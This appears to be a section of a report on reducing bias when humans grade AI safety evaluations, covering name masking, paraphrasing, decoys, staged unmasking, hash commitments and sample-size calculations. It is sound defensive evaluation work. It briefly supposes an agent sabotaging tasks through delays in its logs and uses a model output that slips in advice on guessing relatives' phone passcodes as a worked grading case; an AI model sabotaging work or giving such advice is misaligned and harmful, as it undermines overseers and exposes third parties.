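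### What each remedy may destroy

Removing names is the simplest remedy. Models often identify themselves, especially when asked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 private models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two answers, by asking anonymous models "Who are you?" The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, but a safety team that discarded such outputs might lose an unusual part of its sample. Replacing the name with a neutral word is better, and fails only when the name is part of what graders are judging. For example, if a model introduces itself to a patient as "Claire, your nurse", graders can't see the violation once the introduction is deleted.

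Putting every output into the same format removes some clues, but the wording can still provide others. It can also remove information about safety, since numbered steps make dangerous instructions easier to follow and a warning in bold at the top is more useful than one in the last line. The heart trial also lost information this way. Its AI could trace every heartbeat, but He and colleagues showed cardiologists only one so that its work would look like a sonographer's. The trial may therefore have tested a weaker version of the tool. Teams should at least wait until the model has answered before changing the format, because asking it to write in plain text, as Sun and colleagues did in one test, changes the behaviour being evaluated.

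Paraphrasing hides more, but it also loses more of the original. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite human texts to disguise who wrote them. On private peer reviews, two models' success at naming the author fell from about 41% to 15%, but on Reddit comments Opus 5.5's fell only from 16.8% to 10.4%. Paraphrasing can also change details that matter a great deal to a safety grader. It might turn "up to 1 gram" into "about 1 gram", repair a command that would never have run, or soften a threat. The grader would then be judging the paraphrasing model's work along with the original model's. A team that paraphrases should show graders the original before they reach a final verdict.

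Mixing outputs from several models prevents graders from knowing that a whole batch came from the same model, though it can also hide patterns. An unexplained delay in one agent's log means little, but the same delay in forty logs from one model might be sabotage. Someone other than the graders can look for such patterns after the grading is finished.

Teams can also add decoys, such as outputs that one model writes in another's style, to make style a less reliable clue. Models can imitate at least some writers. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 166 Reddit users whom it knew and could identify from their real comments. For 45% of these users, it later attributed at least one of the imitations to the user it had imitated. Decoys leave the real outputs intact, but graders who know about them may dismiss a strange but real output as a decoy. If most decoys are harmless, graders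 may also come to expect harmless outputs.

Swapped labels, like the shuffled names in Betley and colleagues' spreadsheet, help measure the effect of a displayed name but don't hide the author. A grader who recognises Claude's writing under the name "Gemini" may stop trusting the rest of the file, including the parts that are true and necessary. Verdicts reached under a false name also shouldn't count towards the model's published results.

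### Wrong guesses and partial masking

A wrong guess about which model wrote a text can bias a grader as much as a correct one. The three best models in Desai and colleagues' study attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to Claude. Suppose human graders make the same mistake and are lenient towards Claude because they trust Anthropic. If they attribute 90 of 100 Kimi outputs to Claude and 10 to Kimi, Bang's index is −0.80, so they haven't identified the model. But Kimi still benefits from Anthropic's reputation. To detect this, a team needs to ask graders for their guesses before grading, then compare verdicts by the model they named.

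Masking can still help when graders guess some of what it hides. A grader who suspects that an output came from Claude has less reason to rely on Claude's reputation than one who has seen the name. Masking may also hide the model's version even when the developer is obvious. This helps a company compare a new model with its predecessor, because graders may recognise the company's style in both without knowing which is new.

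*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* similarly recommends masking the people who assess the results of medical trials where possible, even though surgeons usually know which operation they performed. For example, an outside observer can assess photographs taken before and after treatment.

Some facts leave no trace in the output. Graders can't learn from an agent's log that one more failure would delay the model's release, or that a colleague has already marked the log unsafe. As long as nobody mentions these facts, a team can hide them as completely as a laboratory hides the suspect's profile from a DNA analyst.

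## How would an evaluation team run staged grading and check that it works?

Staged grading applies sequential unmasking to a model's outputs. Each grader judges an output with as little context as possible, locks in a verdict, and then learns more in a fixed order. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on human safety graders, so a team that adopts it should check whether it improves the graders' verdicts.

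### Preparing the file

A case manager, who knows the full context and does no grading, prepares the file. The case manager first writes down the exact question and the rubric, because they determine which facts are relevant, then lists everything else in the file and decides whether graders will see each item at the start, later or never.

The LSU-E worksheet suits this job. Its designers, Quigley-McBride and colleagues, rated common kinds of forensic information after reviewing experiments on how they affect examiners. Several of these kinds of information have close counterparts in grading. On all three of the worksheet's scales, 5 is the worst score.

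| Forensic information | Counterpart in grading | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | Output | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ranking from a fingerprint database search | Automated judge's score | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Results of similar past cases | Model's safety record | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same evidence | Earlier grader's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 |
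| Which side hired the examiner | Which developer is paying | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Knowing that the result is key to someone's case | Knowing that a release depends on the verdict | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Everything except the evidence itself scores 4 or 5 for biasing power, so that scale barely helps to order the facts. Irrelevance separates them better, but a team shouldn't copy these scores uncritically. The 3 for past results makes them seem too relevant for most safety grading, since a model's record can't change whether a particular output breaks a rule. Quigley-McBride and colleagues note that past results bias examiners less when they are mixed, such as a 60/40 split. The record of a model that almost never breaks the rules would therefore create a stronger expectation than that of one that often does.

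The case manager should complete one worksheet for the whole set of outputs before anyone starts grading. If the case manager decided when to reveal each fact separately for each output, they could steer the verdicts, even unintentionally. Each output also needs its own random code in place of the model's name.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a Dutch unit with a similar division of labour. Only one examiner knows the context of a case, and that examiner judges the quality of the fingermark and decides how much effort to put into the search. Examiners also don't handle cases from their own region. A developer could likewise keep employees from grading a model they helped build.

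### Grading in stages

With the file ready, grading has five steps:

1. The grader receives the prompt, the output, the rubric and any fact without which the question makes no sense, such as the list of tools an agent could use.
2. The grader enters a verdict, the passages that support it and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and guesses which model wrote the output. The grading software then locks the entry.
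3. The case manager reveals the next relevant fact, starting with the least biasing. The grader keeps or changes the verdict, gives a reason and a new confidence, and locks that entry too.
4. This continues until the grader has seen every relevant fact. The model's name and the consequences of the verdict stay hidden throughout.
5. Another grader reviews every reversal of a confident verdict.

Graders should be able to ask for a missing fact instead of guessing it. NIST slides on handwriting examination describe a procedure in which an examiner can ask the context manager for more information, and the context manager then contacts the investigator. The examiner submits a draft report before receiving the complete file, and afterwards assesses whether the masking worked. In a safety evaluation, the case manager should log each request and give the answer to everyone who grades that output.

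The review in step 5 follows the 2015 proposal by Dror and colleagues. The reason for the change determines what the reviewing grader should see. If the original grader admits to misreading the output, the reviewer needs only the file from the first stage. If a new fact changed the verdict, the reviewer needs that fact too, but shouldn't see either of the original grader's verdicts. The team should review reversals in both directions. If it reviewed only changes to "unsafe", reviews could move verdicts in only one direction, as under New York's old regrading rule.

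### One borderline output

Suppose a user tells a model that their father has died and asks how to get into his phone. The model explains how to request access from the manufacturer with a death certificate, suggests trying family birthdays as the passcode, and ends with some general remarks about passcodes. Under the rubric, a response is unsafe if it helps someone get into another person's device when the model had no good reason to think they were entitled to access it.

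| What the grader sees | Verdict and confidence | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, output and rubric | Unsafe, 60% | The birthday tip would help a thief just as much, and the model knows nothing about the user |
| The model's instructions: a law firm runs the service and has confirmed that each user is the executor of the estate | Safe, 85% | New fact: the model had good reason to think the user was entitled |
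| Reference answer: refer the user to the manufacturer and say nothing about passcodes | Safe, 75% | No change: the rubric allows this advice for someone entitled to the phone |
| Passages that an automated judge picked out for and against the response, without its verdict | Unsafe, 95% | Missed passage: the last line says the same birthdays often open other relatives' phones |

The grader changed the verdict twice and ended back at "unsafe", so a team that compared only the first and last verdicts would wrongly conclude that the context had made no difference. The law firm's check settled the original doubt, and the final verdict depends on a line that the grader had overlooked from the start. Because the last change reversed a fairly confident verdict, another grader reads the output with the law firm's instructions but without the earlier verdicts.

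The case manager held back the automated judge's verdict because graders may follow it even when it is wrong, as people did in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The judge has to pick out passages that suggest a violation and passages that suggest there was none, because if it looked only for violations, this stage could only make the graders' verdicts stricter.

### Which verdict to report

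A team should decide before grading which verdict will count, so that it can't choose the more convenient one afterwards. If graders had every relevant fact at the start, their first verdict should count unless they later find a plain mistake. If a relevant fact comes later, the verdict given after the last such fact should count. In the phone case, the final verdict of "unsafe" should count because the law firm's check was relevant and the overlooked line was a plain mistake.

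The team should publish both verdicts if readers will combine them with facts that the graders learned during grading. A reader who already knows that a law firm runs the service can then see how much the final verdict depends on that fact.

The team should also publish both the first and final results if many verdicts changed, even when the totals hardly moved. Suppose graders mark 44 of 200 outputs unsafe at first (22%) and 36 at the end (18%). If 12 outputs went from unsafe to safe and 4 went the other way, graders changed 16 verdicts, twice the net change of 8. A list of the reasons for each change would show whether graders were correcting mistakes, using relevant facts or giving in to a suggestion.

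### Teams that already grade in stages

BusinessCaseBench, a test of how well models analyse business school cases, comes close to this procedure. An automated judge scores the answers. To check it, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, had three people with experience of grading such cases work through seven steps:

1. Decide whether the question and the reference solution are usable.
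2. Write a rubric with at least three criteria.
3. Read the model's answer for the first time and mark which criteria it meets.
4. Read the automatically generated rubric and rate it.
5. Read the automated judge's score and reasoning and rate them.
6. Compare the two rubrics.
7. Compare the two scores and say which is better.

Writing the rubric before reading the answer prevents graders from adjusting their standards to suit it. They can't revise their grade at any step, so the automated score can't influence it. But they could read the reference solution throughout, so it could still influence their grades.

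The graders' reactions changed once they saw the judge's work. All three had independently graded the same ten answers, and their scores correlated only moderately with the judge's (Spearman's ρ = 0.54, where 1 would mean the same ranking). The judge was also 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average. But after seeing its work, they rated 96% of its scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of comparisons they preferred its score or considered the two equivalent.

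One explanation is that these answers have no single correct score. The graders scored within ten points of each other only 46.7% of the time, not much more often than they scored within ten points of the judge (40%). Another explanation is that the judge's written reasoning persuaded them. The study can't distinguish between the two, so the scores graders gave before seeing the judge's work are better evidence of its quality than their later approval.

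The language-learning company Duolingo used staging to label sentences in eleven languages by what they reveal about the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026, *WhoSaidIt*). Annotators saw a model's labels only after making their own first judgements. A senior expert then reviewed a random sample and some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence for a change.

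The model's labels were useful at this late stage because people miss things in routine work. Annotators who had earlier worked through large batches often found only about half the sentences that deserved a label, judging by the final labels. The model caught some of the rest, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The miss rate in ordinary work was probably lower, since the researchers had chosen many of these sentences because the model disagreed with the earlier labels.

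Reviewing disagreements can also bias the results. Each label is either yes or no, so when the expert changes the annotator's label in a disagreement, the new label always matches the model's. If the annotator and the model make the same mistake, only the random sample can reveal it. A safety team that reviews only disagreements with its automated judge will make the judge look more accurate than it is. Gao and colleagues' rule of keeping the annotator's label in doubtful cases reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Their study also had only one main annotator per language and no group that saw the model's labels first, so it doesn't show how much anchoring the staging prevented.

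### Proving that the verdict came first

Outsiders can't easily tell whether graders entered their verdicts before learning the context. Pardasani and Singh, whose pilot on model names was inconclusive, propose proving the order with a hash, a short code computed from a text. Changing the text changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code.

In their system, an automated judge combines its score with a secret random string, called a salt, and publishes the hash of the two. The system then reveals which model wrote the answer. The judge then publishes the score and the salt, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the score hasn't changed. The salt is essential when there are only two possible verdicts, because without it anyone could hash "safe" and "unsafe" and see which one matched.

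Pardasani and Singh store the hashes on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. It would be simpler for a safety team to send the hashes to an outside auditor before the case manager reveals anything. The auditor should accept only one hash per grader for each output, because otherwise a grader could commit to both verdicts and later disclose whichever suited them.

A matching hash proves when the grader fixed the verdict, but it doesn't show what the grader knew at the time. The grader may have heard the model's name from a colleague or recognised the model's style. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that automated judges could recognise a model by its style.

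### What evaluation reports disclose

Few readers will check hashes, but the team can at least state in its published report whether graders were masked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. One of its 28 criteria covers how human graders worked. To meet the minimum, a report must describe the grading instructions and state whether grading was blinded. For full credit, it must also give the number of graders per item and explain how the team settled disagreements. Other criteria cover who the graders were, how the team recruited them and how well they agreed.

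STREAM assesses only how an evaluation is reported, so "grading was not blinded" is an acceptable answer. A bare "yes, it was blinded" would also be acceptable, although it could mean that graders didn't know the model's name but did know the expected verdict. The example in the standard is more specific. Three graders judged each answer without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. If they still disagreed after a 15-minute discussion, they dropped the question, which removed 7% of the responses. A safety team that dropped disputed items this way would lose many of its borderline outputs, which context is most likely to affect.

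STREAM's reporting criteria for automated judges cover the model, its instructions and any comparison with human graders, but not what information the judge had about the answer's author. Readers could therefore miss a judge's bias towards certain names, even in a report that meets every criterion.

A useful disclosure about staged grading would need only a few sentences to cover what graders saw at each stage, how many verdicts changed in each direction, and how often graders correctly guessed what the team had hidden. Many system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have left out even more basic information. McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the cards varied widely in detail and that many didn't adequately explain how the developer had run its evaluations.

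### What staging costs

Forensic laboratories offer little guidance on cost because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, very few have successfully introduced significant measures against bias. One exception is Costa Rica's Department of Forensic Sciences, which tried linear sequential unmasking, training and blind proficiency tests in its document section and then planned to expand them.

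The closest cost information is for testing examiners rather than staging their work. It comes from a forensic laboratory in Houston, which gives examiners test cases disguised as real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports significant initial spending on supplies. After that, preparing the samples cost little each year compared with ordinary proficiency tests, except in toxicology.

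Staging mainly adds time, since safety graders need no laboratory supplies. If a grader takes eight minutes to read and judge an output and one minute to consider each of three later facts, staging adds three minutes, or nearly 40%. The case manager's work and the second reviews add more time.

A team that can't mask every output could mask only a sample. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) describes blind re-examination, in which a second examiner repeats the key judgements without the biasing context. For example, masked graders could regrade 50 outputs chosen at random from a set of 500.

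The Houston laboratory has second examiners verify some firearms work in a similar way. In 8 of 40 cases, the two examiners reached different conclusions and then discussed the evidence until they agreed. A safety team should keep both original verdicts even after the graders agree, because the team can't tell from the joint verdict how often independent graders differ.

### Designing a fair test

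Staging may not make graders rely less on context. In the gunshot study by Dror and colleagues, experts relied on the context more than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first. A team can find out whether its own graders react this way by randomly assigning them to three groups that judge the same outputs:

- The full-context group sees everything at once.
- The masked group sees only the file from the first stage.
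- The staged group starts with that file and then sees the rest in order.

To measure bias, the team needs some context that should not affect the verdict. For each output, the team could tell a random half of the graders in each group, full-context and staged, that an earlier grader marked it "safe", and tell the other half that it was marked "unsafe". The staged group would see this label only after locking in a first verdict. If staging works, the label should shift the staged group's final verdicts less than the full-context group's.

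The false labels must concern only facts that don't affect the correct verdict. Telling graders that an app for children is a tool for hospital pharmacists would change the correct verdict, so a change in their verdicts wouldn't show bias. The team should tell graders about the deception afterwards and leave the affected verdicts out of its official results.

The staged and masked groups see the same file at first, so their first verdicts should be similar. If the staged group's first verdicts are worse, its graders may be reading less carefully because they know they can change their verdicts later.

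A smaller verdict shift shows only that graders follow the label less. To find out whether they also make fewer mistakes, the team needs some outputs whose correct verdicts were settled before the test, without using the same graders. For example, specialists could run a command in an isolated system to see whether it works, or the team could plant a subtle violation in an agent's log. Obvious cases won't help much, because graders will probably get them right in every group.

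For some of these outputs, the correct grade should depend on facts that only the full-context and staged groups see, such as the deployment setting. If the masked group makes more mistakes on them, the difference shows how much hiding useful context reduces grading accuracy.

### Why each grader should judge an output only once

An automated judge can grade each output twice, once masked and once with full context, in separate sessions. This is less reliable with human graders because they remember the output and their first verdict. They may repeat that verdict to seem consistent, which would hide a real effect of the context. Or they may notice something new on the second reading, which would look like an effect of the context.

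Waiting a few months before the same graders judge an output again would weaken their memory but wouldn't solve the problem, because some verdicts would change through noise alone and graders who have seen the full context can't unlearn it. Each group should therefore have different graders for the same output. The team can then pair verdicts on that output, as in the clinical trials where two assessors judged the same patient.

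### How many outputs the test needs

Suppose a team compares masked and full-context verdicts on the same outputs. It expects the full-context verdict to be more lenient in 12% of pairs, stricter in 4%, and the same in 84%. The verdict shift is then 4 − 12 = −8 percentage points.

With a = 0.12 and b = 0.04, the usual formula for paired yes-or-no results gives the number of pairs, n:

n = (1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²))² / (a − b)²

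n = (0.784 + 0.329)² / 0.0064 ≈ 194

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test would detect an effect of this size four times out of five. With 194 pairs, the team should expect about 23 lenient changes and 8 strict ones.

The 12% and 4% figures need to include ordinary disagreement between two graders. If that disagreement adds 5 points in each direction, the figures become 17% and 9%. The shift is still 8 points, but the team now needs 317 pairs to detect it. A small pilot in which both graders see the same context would measure the ordinary disagreement.

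The formula also treats every pair as independent, which isn't true when the same people grade many outputs, because one lenient grader can affect every pair they contribute to. Suppose each pair of graders judges 20 outputs, and their results have an intraclass correlation of 0.05, a modest tendency for results from the same two people to be alike. The number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, from 194 to about 379, which requires 19 pairs of graders, or 38 people.

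Even that would show only that context affects verdicts. Testing whether staging reduces the effect is much harder, because the team has to compare two verdict shifts, each with its own uncertainty. If a label shifts verdicts by 8 points with full context and 4 points with staging, and graders disagree on 16% of outputs in both cases, the team needs about 1,530 pairs in each group. That is nearly eight times the original 194, before allowing for shared graders.

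A smaller test would give both groups the same flattering label and compare their final verdicts directly. If staging made the verdicts 8 points stricter, about 194 pairs could again be enough. But the team couldn't tell whether staging had weakened the label's influence or made graders stricter about everything. The team would need the independently settled outputs to see which verdicts were right.

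### When less bias doesn't mean less error

Staging can reduce bias and still make individual grades less accurate. Suppose graders rate how harmful an output is from 0 to 100. Bias is how far their average rating is from the correct one, and noise is how widely their ratings scatter around that average, measured by the standard deviation. Together they determine the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

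Suppose the bias is 10 and the noise is 15 when graders see the full context, and that staging lowers the bias to 4 but raises the noise to 18. The noise might rise because graders fill the gaps in the first file with different assumptions and then stick to them.

| Method | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 100 | 225 | 325 |
| Staged | 16 | 324 | 340 |

Staging has removed more than half the bias, but a typical rating is now slightly further from the correct one, which a team that measured only the verdict shift would miss.

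Adding graders changes the result, because averaging independent ratings reduces noise but not the bias that graders share. With two graders per output, the noise² term halves. The error becomes 100 + 112.5 = 212.5 with full context and 16 + 162 = 178 with staging, so staging is now more accurate.

Averaging over many outputs also cancels most of the noise but leaves the bias, so if a team wants a model's average score on 200 outputs, staging would help even with one grader per output. But a team deciding whether a single log shows sabotage has no other outputs to average over, so it should have several people grade that log independently.
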